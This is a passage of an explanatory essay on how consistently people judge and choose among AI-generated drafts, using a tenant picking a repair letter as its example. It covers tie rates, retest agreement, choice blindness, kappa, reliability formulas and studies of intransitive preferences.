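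Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with their ratings for meaning, and a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with their ratings for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation for meaning, 0.61. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 got an overall rating of 2 out of 5.

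Some of the similarity comes from the request itself. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, had nine models repeatedly list answers to the Infinity-Chat requests. Narrow requests, such as paraphrasing a sentence, left little room for variety. For broad requests, such as inventing a title, the models often had stable alternatives to their usual first answer. A request for a repair letter is probably narrow, since the facts and the demand are fixed.

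Options with similar text can still differ greatly in quality. If two letters differ only in the date by which the landlord must reply, one may still be much more useful than the other. High textual similarity is a good reason to suspect that the options differ little in quality, but only comparisons by people who know what they want can confirm it.

### How often people call a tie

If outputs are often hard to tell apart, people who are allowed to declare a tie should often do so. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets from arenas, websites where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the votes in each dataset were ties, and the datasets contain 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller test in which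 people marked 39 of 96 pairs (41 percent) as equally good. Visitors to the arena of *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, had to pick the sloppier of two outputs or mark both, and they marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes (24 percent).

The rate of ties also depends on the question people are asked. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models after conversations of at least three turns. When people named an overall winner, 10 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, but 65 percent did when they judged trust, ethics and safety. All these comparisons were between different models, except the 96 pairs, which came from two versions of one system. Sixteen letters from a single model might well produce more ties, because models repeat themselves so much.

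A tie can mean that the person noticed no difference. It can also mean that the person saw a difference but valued both options equally, as with the friendly and the stern letter, or that the options are good in such different ways that the person cannot rank them. Jiang and colleagues gave their raters a single answer to cover both pairs that were "similar" and pairs where it was "hard to tell" which was better, so their data cannot separate these cases.

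A small improvement can help show whether two options are equally good or incomparable. Suppose the tenant cannot choose between the friendly letter and the stern one, and the assistant improves the friendly letter slightly. If the two were exactly equal, the tenant should now prefer the improved letter to the stern one. If the tenant still cannot choose, the letters may be incomparable. The test works only if the tenant reliably prefers the improved letter to the original friendly one. Otherwise the improvement may be too small to notice.

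Ties are also a poor measure of how close two options are. Tang and colleagues found that ties were more common for very easy questions and for highly objective ones, by about 37 and 35 percent. They were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Two models with different average ratings can still give equally good answers to an easy question, so this finding does not rule out a link with the quality of the particular answers. But even in theory the link can be weak. Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with ties:

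$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here η is one option's advantage over the other and ν is the general tendency to call ties on that question. If ν is 1, equal options tie 33 percent of the time, options one JND apart tie 30 percent of the time, and options two JNDs apart still tie 23 percent of the time.

### Running a pilot

Measuring the spread properly in a pilot takes many judgments, so it suits an organization that will use the same assistant repeatedly. For example, a housing charity might want to know whether to give its clients one draft or let them choose from sixteen. It could pick six letters at random from a batch and ask twenty volunteers to compare all fifteen pairs with a particular client's aims in mind.

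The charity should let volunteers mark a tie, and can then ask which letter they would send if they had to pick one. The forced choices are used to place the letters on a scale, and the ties show where volunteers felt unsure. If most volunteers mark a tie but 70 percent then pick the same letter, the letters differ slightly in perceived quality. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend against a tie option because it complicates the analysis, which is sound advice if the scale is the only aim.

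Next, the charity converts the forced choices into distances. The software that accompanies the guide by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk finds the six values that best fit all the choices together, and it can handle pairs where every choice went the same way. The standard deviation of the six values estimates the quality spread in JNDs. The table shows what different spreads would mean for a chooser with the tenant's JND of 9.5 points and no stable error.

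| Quality spread (JNDs) | Selector accuracy (ρ) | Chance of picking the better of two random letters | Gain from sixteen letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 85% | 29.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 74% | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 64% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 57% | 1.0 |

Small pilots exaggerate the spread, because chance alone makes some letters look better. If ten people compare two identical letters, one letter will get at least seven votes about a third of the time, which would put the letters at least 0.8 JNDs apart. With twenty people, a split at least that lopsided happens 12 percent of the time. Disagreement between volunteers also counts as noise in this model, so a group's JND may be larger than any one member's. The scale is based on impressions, so it also includes differences that come from stable error. If all the volunteers overrate legal-sounding letters, the spread will look larger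 than it is.

The last step is to merge near-duplicates. Wigler and Tsfasman do this for short answers by grouping those with similar embeddings and treating each group as one concept. For letters, it is probably safer to match sentence by sentence and check dates, sums and legal claims separately. People can also do the grouping themselves. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that merges many outputs into one branching graph. In their experiments, the graph helped people judge which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, but a plain list worked better for finding specific differences.

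Merging near-identical letters saves reading time. Suppose the sixteen letters are four distinct letters in four near-identical copies each. A tenant who reads all sixteen as if they were separate gains about 8.4 points. A tenant who reads one copy of each distinct letter gains 7.3 points in a quarter of the time. A tenant who reads each distinct letter four times independently and averages the impressions takes as long as reading all sixteen, but gains 9.2 points.

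A tenant with one letter to send can get a rough answer by comparing three or four randomly chosen drafts, and doesn't need a pilot with 300 judgments. If the tenant can't tell which is best, reading the other twelve probably isn't worth the time, unless the drafts differ in ways that are hard to see.

### When confusing two options costs little

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two alternatives seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. This observation, known as Fredkin's paradox, suggests that noise may be less of a worry when options are close. If the tenant cannot tell two letters apart, sending the worse one should do little harm.

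The Thurstone model supports the reply as long as there is no stable error. The expected loss from a comparison is the difference in quality multiplied by the chance of picking the worse letter. When the letters are 2 points apart, the tenant picks the worse one 44 percent of the time and loses 0.9 points on average. When they are 30 points apart, the tenant picks the worse one only 2 percent of the time and loses 0.5 points on average. The loss is largest, at only 2.4 points, when the letters are about one JND apart. The tenant might as well toss a coin when two letters are close, because deliberating over them wastes time.

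That limit of 2.4 points grows with the noise. A tenant with 40 points of noise has a JND of 38 points and could lose nearly 10 points on a pair that seemed almost equal. Fredkin's observation is about how attractive the options seem, but the points lost by a mistake depend on how good the options are.

The reply fails when people can't see a difference that matters. Suppose two letters read equally well, but one contains a sentence that wrongly admits the tenant is behind on the rent. If that sentence makes the letter 40 points worse and the tenant overlooks it, choosing by coin toss loses 20 points on average. The 65 percent tie rate for trust, ethics and safety may include such cases. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations gave people too little to judge safety by.

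People may also choose by visible features when the important ones are hidden. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from a French arena, excluding ties. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other features of presentation, they found that each standard deviation of difference in bold text went with 11 percent higher odds of winning for the answer with more of it. The same difference in vocabulary variety went with 17 percent higher odds. These are correlations, and good answers may tend to have both features. Still, the tenant may have missed what matters, whether they clearly prefer one letter or find the two equally good. Before tossing a coin, the tenant should check that both letters have the right dates and sums and admit nothing untrue.

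## Measuring how consistent human judgments of AI outputs are

One choice is not enough to tell how noisy the tenant's judgment was. If the tenant compares the same letters a few days later, when nothing about the landlord has changed, and chooses differently, the difference is selector noise. The most direct measure of this noise is test-retest agreement, the share of choices that a person repeats. Researchers more often report inter-annotator agreement, the share of choices on which two people agree, which is harder to interpret.

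### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of people's choices between AI answers. Participants saw two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had facts about the participant when it wrote one answer but not the other. Participants rated one answer much better or slightly better, or rated the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent), compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They repeated 74 percent of their strong preferences (34 of 46) and 59 percent of their slight ones (17 of 29).

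Strong preferences should be more stable, since noise is less likely to reverse a large difference, but with so few comparisons a 15-point gap could easily be chance. The overall figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent if the comparisons are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons.

The retest figure also depends on how the study handled ties. All 75 comparisons began with a slight or strong preference, so the figure leaves out pairs that a participant first called equal. A comparison counted as consistent if the participant preferred the same answer both times. A tie on the second occasion therefore seems to count as a disagreement, although that is a smaller change than reversing a preference. In the main part of the study, 18 percent of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were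 ties, about 14 of the 24 apparent changes of mind were ties and only 10 were reversals. Counting each tie as half an agreement would raise the figure from 68 to 77 percent. The true increase is probably smaller, because people who had a preference three days earlier should call fewer ties.

Such counting rules can substantially change the measured rate of agreement. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), people and an AI judge gave different verdicts on 67 of 292 pairs. In 47 of these, they leaned the same way but differed on whether the gap was large enough to count as a win. They preferred opposite answers in only 20. Agreement was therefore 77 percent if all 67 pairs count as disagreements, and 93 percent if only those 20 do.

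The pairs in the memory study also differed more than usual, because a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. Sixteen letters from one assistant probably differ less, so the tenant may be less consistent than these participants.

People can be more consistent when they judge something other than preference. Qiu and colleagues had raters score the similarity of AI answers on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. The raters gave exactly the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for form in 18 and for meaning in 19. The two-thirds rate for overall similarity is close to the figure in the memory study, but raters are much less likely to repeat one of five scores by chance than one of two choices.

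### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before anyone rated chatbots. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Answers with no real opinion behind them are called non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1995 article, the psychologist Paul Slovic discussed the idea that people construct preferences when asked, which De Freitas and colleagues apply to consumers.

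Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to the ratings that companies use to train AI models. In one of their datasets, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a hundred-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases where one person had scored two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (20 percent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

They then kept only the inconsistent cases in which the request, the answer and the model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Cases were included only if they differed by at least 15 points, so they can't be used to estimate how often people change their rating of identical text, but they are useful examples of what goes wrong when people do.

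Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. In one, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any preference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. The last seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

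These labels are interpretations. The researchers labeled all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes, but they used the type of content to help them decide, so the pattern partly reflects how they assigned the labels. A highly unstable constructed preference and a non-attitude can also produce the same scores.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Nobody rated the same request twice, but 100 people rated pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 71 percent were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. These figures measure sensitivity to wording as well as noise, so they are not retest figures either.

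The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just symmetrical noise. But the scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates everything above 85 can never give two ratings 15 points apart.

One objection is that this is already covered by a model such as Thurstone's, in which a person who picks one answer on 75 percent of occasions has a weak preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that the model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a response to wording or screen position, or from no preference at all.

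For the tenant, the distinction affects how much harm a mistake does. The tenant may have no view on whether a letter should end with "Yours sincerely" or "Kind regards", and choosing at random does no harm. The choice between a friendly letter and a stern one matters more, and an angry phone call that afternoon may decide it. A retest can detect influences that change from day to day, such as the phone call, but not constant ones, such as a screen that always shows the legal heading first.

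### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice that they are looking at an option they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and people missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short answers. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to give a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent), and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

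The page with the swapped answer did not show the other one or indicate whether the participant had picked answer A or B, so people had to remember what they had just read to notice the swap. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to recognize an answer as the one they rejected. Wu leaves to future work the question of whether they would have chosen differently if they had seen both answers again. Someone who reliably prefers the same answer in a side-by-side comparison could still miss such a swap.

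Many participants also seem to have remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the reason they gave matched the answer they had originally chosen. In 71, the reason was too vague to match either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Participants clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only 42 swaps, about a fifth of the total. AI models did the initial sorting of these reasons.

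The choices may not have mattered much to the participants, either. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time. The tenant knows the situation and cares about the outcome, but would still be wise to compare the final text with the chosen draft, because a confirmation page that shows only one letter may not reveal a mix-up.

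### How often two people agree

Early studies of AI training data reported agreement rates of about 63 to 76 percent. Wu cites 63 percent agreement between researchers and paid raters for a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists 73 percent for answers to general instructions and 76 percent for summaries.

Results from 2026 vary more, and much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people to choose between arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56 percent of the time. The task is close to the tenant's situation because one model wrote all the arguments, on a single topic.

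Emotional conversations are also hard for outsiders to judge. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, had people talk with AI models and then rank three versions of each reply, one of which they had drafted themselves. Three other people tried to predict these preferences for seven of the conversations. Their accuracy ranged from 50 to 72 percent, so the least accurate did no better than guessing.

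Agreement is higher when experts compare long reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 58 percent of the pairs. Agreement is higher still when people apply a fixed rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior by AI models, reports 89 percent agreement on whether a response broke a specified rule.

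The highest figure comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), in which nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, so they probably ranged from correct to useless. They also covered 100 different questions, so some of the agreement may reflect which questions the model could handle. Agreement of that kind would not help anyone choose among several answers to one question.

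A correlation this high depends on how much the options differ in quality, as well as on the raters. If the spread in quality among Tiwari's answers were a fifth as large and the raters' errors stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.967 to 0.54.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

Two people will agree on some answers by chance, and how many depends on how often they use each label. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native Persian speakers labeled AI models' answers about idioms as correct, incorrect or invented. They agreed on 94.0 percent of one model's answers and 91.5 percent of another's. The first model invented idioms so often that two people using the "invented" label most of the time would agree on many of its answers without reading them, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the judgments were more consistent.

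Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two models above, kappa is 0.58 and 0.84. Solving for C gives about 86 percent for the first model and 47 percent for the second, so the second result is more impressive. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can also handle missing ratings.

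When people have to choose one of two options and pick each about equally often, C is 50 percent and kappa is 2A − 1. The 71 percent agreement on research reports gives a kappa of 0.43, and the 56 percent agreement on persuasive arguments gives 0.12. Both match the values the studies report.

Kappa also makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people used four labels to compare items in a task meant to have objective answers, and kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people picked the better of two research proposals, and alpha was only 0.24.

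Even when raters judge the same texts, their agreement depends on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how soothing the replies were but 0.40 on how far the replies endorsed what the user had said. The sample was small, and the second value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Similarly, two volunteers might agree on how polite the tenant's letters are but disagree on which one to send.

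### Converting agreement into reliability

The gain formula uses selector accuracy, which neither raw agreement nor kappa measures. But agreement can be converted into reliability, the correlation between two judgments of the same options, and reliability sets a limit on accuracy.

Suppose the tenant compares two randomly chosen letters on two occasions. Let d₁ be the difference in perceived quality on the first occasion and d₂ the difference on the second. The tenant makes the same choice both times if d₁ and d₂ are both positive or both negative. If the judgments of single letters have reliability r and everything is normally distributed, then d₁ and d₂ also have correlation r. After rescaling both differences to a standard deviation of 1,

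$$d_2 = r\,d_1 + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\;z$$

where z is a normal variable unrelated to d₁. On a graph with d₁ on one axis and z on the other, the possible outcomes form a round cloud, so every direction from the center is equally likely. One line through the center separates the outcomes where the tenant first picks letter A from those where the tenant first picks letter B. Another line does the same for the second choice. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), and the two choices differ only in the two wedges between them. These wedges cover a share arccos(r)/π of the cloud, so

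$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula gives 50 percent for a reliability of 0 and 100 percent for a reliability of 1. Solving it for r gives

$$r = \sin\left(\pi\,(\text{agreement} - 0.5)\right)$$

A test-retest agreement of 68 percent therefore implies a reliability of 0.54.

Reliability is the share of the variance in perceived quality that stays the same from one occasion to the next. If there is no stable error, that constant part is true quality, so reliability equals ρ² and selector accuracy, ρ, is its square root, or 0.73. The table gives this limit for several levels of test-retest agreement. The last column uses the usual quality spread of 10 points.

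| Test-retest agreement | Kappa | Reliability (r) | Highest possible accuracy (ρ) | Highest possible gain from sixteen letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 9.8 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 12.9 |
| 76% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 15.1 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 15.9 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 17.2 |

The limit of 0.73 for the memory study is rough. The confidence interval for agreement alone gives a range of 0.46 to 0.87. The formula also assumes random pairs, but the study selected pairs with large differences and excluded those first judged a tie. Both choices probably raised agreement, while counting later ties as disagreements lowered it.

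People can pick the better option more often than they repeat their own choices. Someone with an accuracy of 0.73 picks the better of two random options 76 percent of the time but repeats only 68 percent of their choices, because an error on either occasion can break the agreement. For the same reason, a program can predict people's choices more often than people agree with each other. The study of research reports treats its 71 percent agreement as a practical upper bound for models that predict the experts' preferences. Under the normal model, however, a program that knew the experts' shared view exactly would match a single expert's choice about 79 percent of the time.

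### Why reliability only sets an upper limit

Stable error can raise a person's test-retest agreement while making their choices worse. With 10 points of noise and no stable error, the tenant's test-retest agreement is 67 percent. Adding a stable error of 10 points in favor of legal-sounding letters lowers accuracy from 0.71 to 0.58 but raises agreement to 73 percent, because the error favors the same letters every time. From the retest result alone, someone would estimate the upper limit on accuracy as 0.82.

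The memory study may contain errors of this kind. The two features that best predicted people's clear preferences were more headings and greater length. If participants liked headings and length for their own sake, they would tend to repeat those choices three days later whether or not the answers were more useful. But the longer answers may have been better, and a retest cannot separate these explanations.

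A person can also apply the wrong standard consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the researchers meant emotionally supportive. Repeating the question will not reveal this mistake, but asking the rater to explain a few choices might.

Tiwari tested two AI judges that scored the same answers three times. They repeated their scores exactly for 97 and 92 percent of the answers, but those scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score.

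### What disagreement between people mixes together

When two people disagree, one or both may have made an error, or they may want different things. Suppose the tenant and a neighbor compare letters, each by their own standard. If their errors are independent and they are equally accurate, the correlation between their impressions is

$$r_{\text{between}} = \rho^2 \times t$$

where t is the correlation between what the two of them truly want. If both have an accuracy of 0.9 but t is only 0.5, because the neighbor prefers a harsher tone, they agree 63 percent of the time. Two people with identical tastes and an accuracy of 0.63 would agree equally often. Choosing among sixteen letters for themselves, people in the first pair would gain 15.9 points each and people in the second 11.1. The older figure of 63 percent could describe either situation.

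A retest helps separate them. The people with different tastes would repeat 80 percent of their choices, while those with an accuracy of 0.63 would repeat only 63 percent. In general, dividing the reliability between two people by their test-retest reliability (or by the geometric mean of their two reliabilities, if these differ) gives the correlation between their stable impressions. For the tenant and the neighbor, this is 0.405/0.81 = 0.5.

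A low result still does not prove a difference in taste, because one person may have a stable error that the other lacks. Stable errors can also increase agreement when people share them. If the tenant and the neighbor both overrate legal-sounding letters, they will agree more often and choose worse letters. Averaging several people's judgments reduces their separate errors but not a shared one.

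Either explanation could account for the tasks with low agreement. People may differ in what persuades them, and they may also be unsure which of two similar arguments is better. The experts comparing research reports agreed more on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). Tastes may vary more in the arts, or quality may be harder to judge there.

### Running a retest

The housing charity could add a retest to its pilot. Twenty volunteers might each compare 30 random pairs of letters with one client's aims in mind, and later repeat 10 of those comparisons. The charity should choose the repeats at random before seeing any answers, because repeating only surprising choices would exaggerate the noise. Leaving out ties would hide some of the noise.

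A three-day delay, as in the memory study, is a reasonable default. Repeating pairs in the same session would partly test memory, since Wu's participants often gave reasons that matched their original choice. After several weeks, the client's situation may have changed in ways that could make a different choice sensible. The repeated pairs should appear at about the same point in both sessions so that tiredness affects them equally.

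Volunteers should not see their earlier answers. The texts and instructions should stay the same, but the two letters should swap sides, as in the similarity ratings by Qiu and colleagues. Otherwise, a volunteer who always picks the left one will look perfectly consistent. Qiu and colleagues also checked that raters were paying attention by including pairs of identical answers, which received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. For its own attention check, the charity could pair an ordinary letter with one addressed to the wrong landlord.

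Volunteers who mark a tie should still make a forced choice, as in the pilot. The charity can apply the conversion formula to the forced choices and separately report how many choices changed to a tie and how many reversed.

Twenty volunteers with 10 repeats each provide 200 repeated comparisons. If agreement is 68 percent, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, which puts the limit on accuracy between roughly 0.59 and 0.83. With 400 repeats, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 0.81. These ranges assume independent comparisons, so recruiting more volunteers is better than asking each one for more repeats.

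A tenant working alone could compare ten pairs of AI outputs one evening and the same pairs again a few days later. Someone who guesses will repeat at least seven of the ten choices 17 percent of the time, so a score of seven is weak evidence of a real preference. A low score is more informative, because someone who repeats 80 percent of their choices in the long run will repeat five or fewer of the ten only 3 percent of the time.

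## Testing whether a person's choices form a ranking

A retest shows whether the tenant repeats a choice between two letters, but not whether choices among several letters form a ranking. Picking "the best" letter assumes that they do. Suppose the tenant prefers a friendly letter (A) to a stern one (B), B to a letter full of legal references (C), and C to A. These choices are intransitive because they form a cycle. No letter is best, because each loses to one of the others.

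In a cycle, the winner depends on the order of comparison. If the tenant compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. The letter introduced last always wins, so whoever orders the letters on the screen could decide which one the tenant sends. The gain formula also doesn't apply, because it gives each letter a single quality score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

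### How many cycles noise produces

Choosing by coin flip produces a cycle among three letters one time in four, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A person with real preferences and some noise produces fewer. If the person rereads both letters for every comparison, so that the noise is new each time, the normal model gives

$$\text{share of cycles} = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)$$

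where r is the reliability of single judgments. For the tenant with 10 points of noise and no stable error, r is 0.5, and 13 percent of random triples form a cycle even though the letters' true qualities form a perfect ranking. Someone who reads each letter once, writes down a score and then compares the scores cannot produce a cycle, however noisy the scores are.

In the housing charity's pilot, each volunteer who compares all fifteen pairs of six letters judges twenty triples. The charity can count the cycles from the number of comparisons each letter wins, w:

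$$\text{cycles} = 20 - \sum \frac{w(w-1)}{2}$$

If the letters win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the choices contain four cycles. Coin flips would produce five on average, and the tenant's level of noise would produce 2.6. One round of comparisons is therefore not enough to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise, so researchers repeat each comparison many times.

The usual test of repeated choices is weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they should also choose x over z at least half the time. The Bradley-Terry model and the simplest Thurstone model both imply this, because in both models a person chooses the higher-scoring of two options more than half the time.

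### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles that noise could not explain. He used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

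Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the higher payoff between neighboring gambles in the series, but the better odds between the first and the last. Over five weekly sessions, these eight made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75 percent of the time, the second over the third 85 percent, the third over the fourth 80 percent and the fourth over the fifth 85 percent, but chose the fifth over the first 85 percent of the time. Tversky selected the participants for this tendency, so the experiment cannot show how common it is, and he did not intend it to.

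Tversky's explanation is that people ignore small differences on one attribute until they add up. Suppose the tenant cares most about legal strength but picks the friendlier letter when two letters differ by less than five points in strength. Letters A, B and C score 60, 64 and 68 for legal strength and 80, 70 and 60 for friendliness. The tenant picks A over B and B over C for friendliness, but C over A for its eight-point legal advantage. Tversky noted that this kind of rule is especially appealing when people cannot judge the main attribute precisely. In an interview, one of the students described using the same rule for the gambles. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, the student did not think so but was not sure.

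In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening. Tversky then designed new applicant profiles for each student, based on how large a difference in ability the student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent expected if the students' choices had satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

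The cycles depended heavily on how far apart the options were. When 36 other students saw the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. Sixteen letters that run in small steps from very friendly to very legalistic would resemble the original gambles, so cycles are more likely among them than among letters with large, obvious differences.

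### Whether changing rankings can explain the cycles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person can have a consistent ranking at every moment and still appear to choose in cycles, because the ranking changes. In their example, a student regularly offers an adviser two of three possible meeting places, and the adviser picks whichever is closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over time, the adviser chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although every choice follows from a ranking by distance.

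They therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1$$

Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. If these choices came from a mixture of rankings, at least 80 percent of the rankings drawn would place A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. If the adviser chooses A over C only 70 percent of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain the choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

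Any ranking of the five gambles in Tversky's experiment can agree with at most four of the five preferences in the student's loop, so if each choice followed some ranking, the five percentages should add up to no more than 400, apart from sampling error. They add up to 410, and the excess is well within the sampling error for 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight participants this way. Six broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

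They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated payoffs and two new sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices significantly violated the inequalities, and both came from the same person. A test at the 5 percent level could produce about that many violations by chance alone.

Someone who chooses by flipping coins also satisfies the inequalities, so satisfying them does not prove that a person has a ranking. One participant in the new study produced 55 cycles in 200 triples, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin flips, and still passed. To explain the choices of Tversky's student, a mixture would have to contain five different rankings, each held about a fifth of the time. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the student ignored small differences.

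The psychologist Michael Birnbaum disputed the method. His *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) contrasts the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice with the assumption that they keep the same preferences for a while and make occasional errors. The difference matters because cycles can go undetected in percentages. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in half of the sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the other half, chooses each option in a pair 50 percent of the time and passes the triangle test. Looking at each session separately would reveal the cycles.

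Both sides nevertheless found few cycles in their own experiments. *Risky decision making*, an article on a related theory of intransitive choice, lists studies by both groups among those that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. In one of these studies, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) objected that Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true rankings. Birnbaum (2010) ran three more tests and found few people whose choices fit any version of the rule of ignoring small differences.

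Ranyard and Taylor still defend Tversky's result in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They acknowledge that recent research has cast doubt on it, but report that many people in replications of the gamble task violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. They explain this with a model in which people compare options one attribute at a time. These violations do not rule out changing rankings, as the adviser example illustrates. Overall, stable cycles within one person seem to be uncommon, and a tenant who finds one should first suspect noise or a change of mind.

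### Cycles among people who each have a ranking

A group can choose in cycles even if every member has a fixed ranking and makes no errors. For example, three housemates must choose one of three letters to send their landlord. The first ranks the letters A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, after the mathematician who described it in 1785. It has the same structure as the adviser's choices, with people in place of days. Asking each housemate again would reveal no inconsistency, because the cycle comes from combining their rankings by majority vote.

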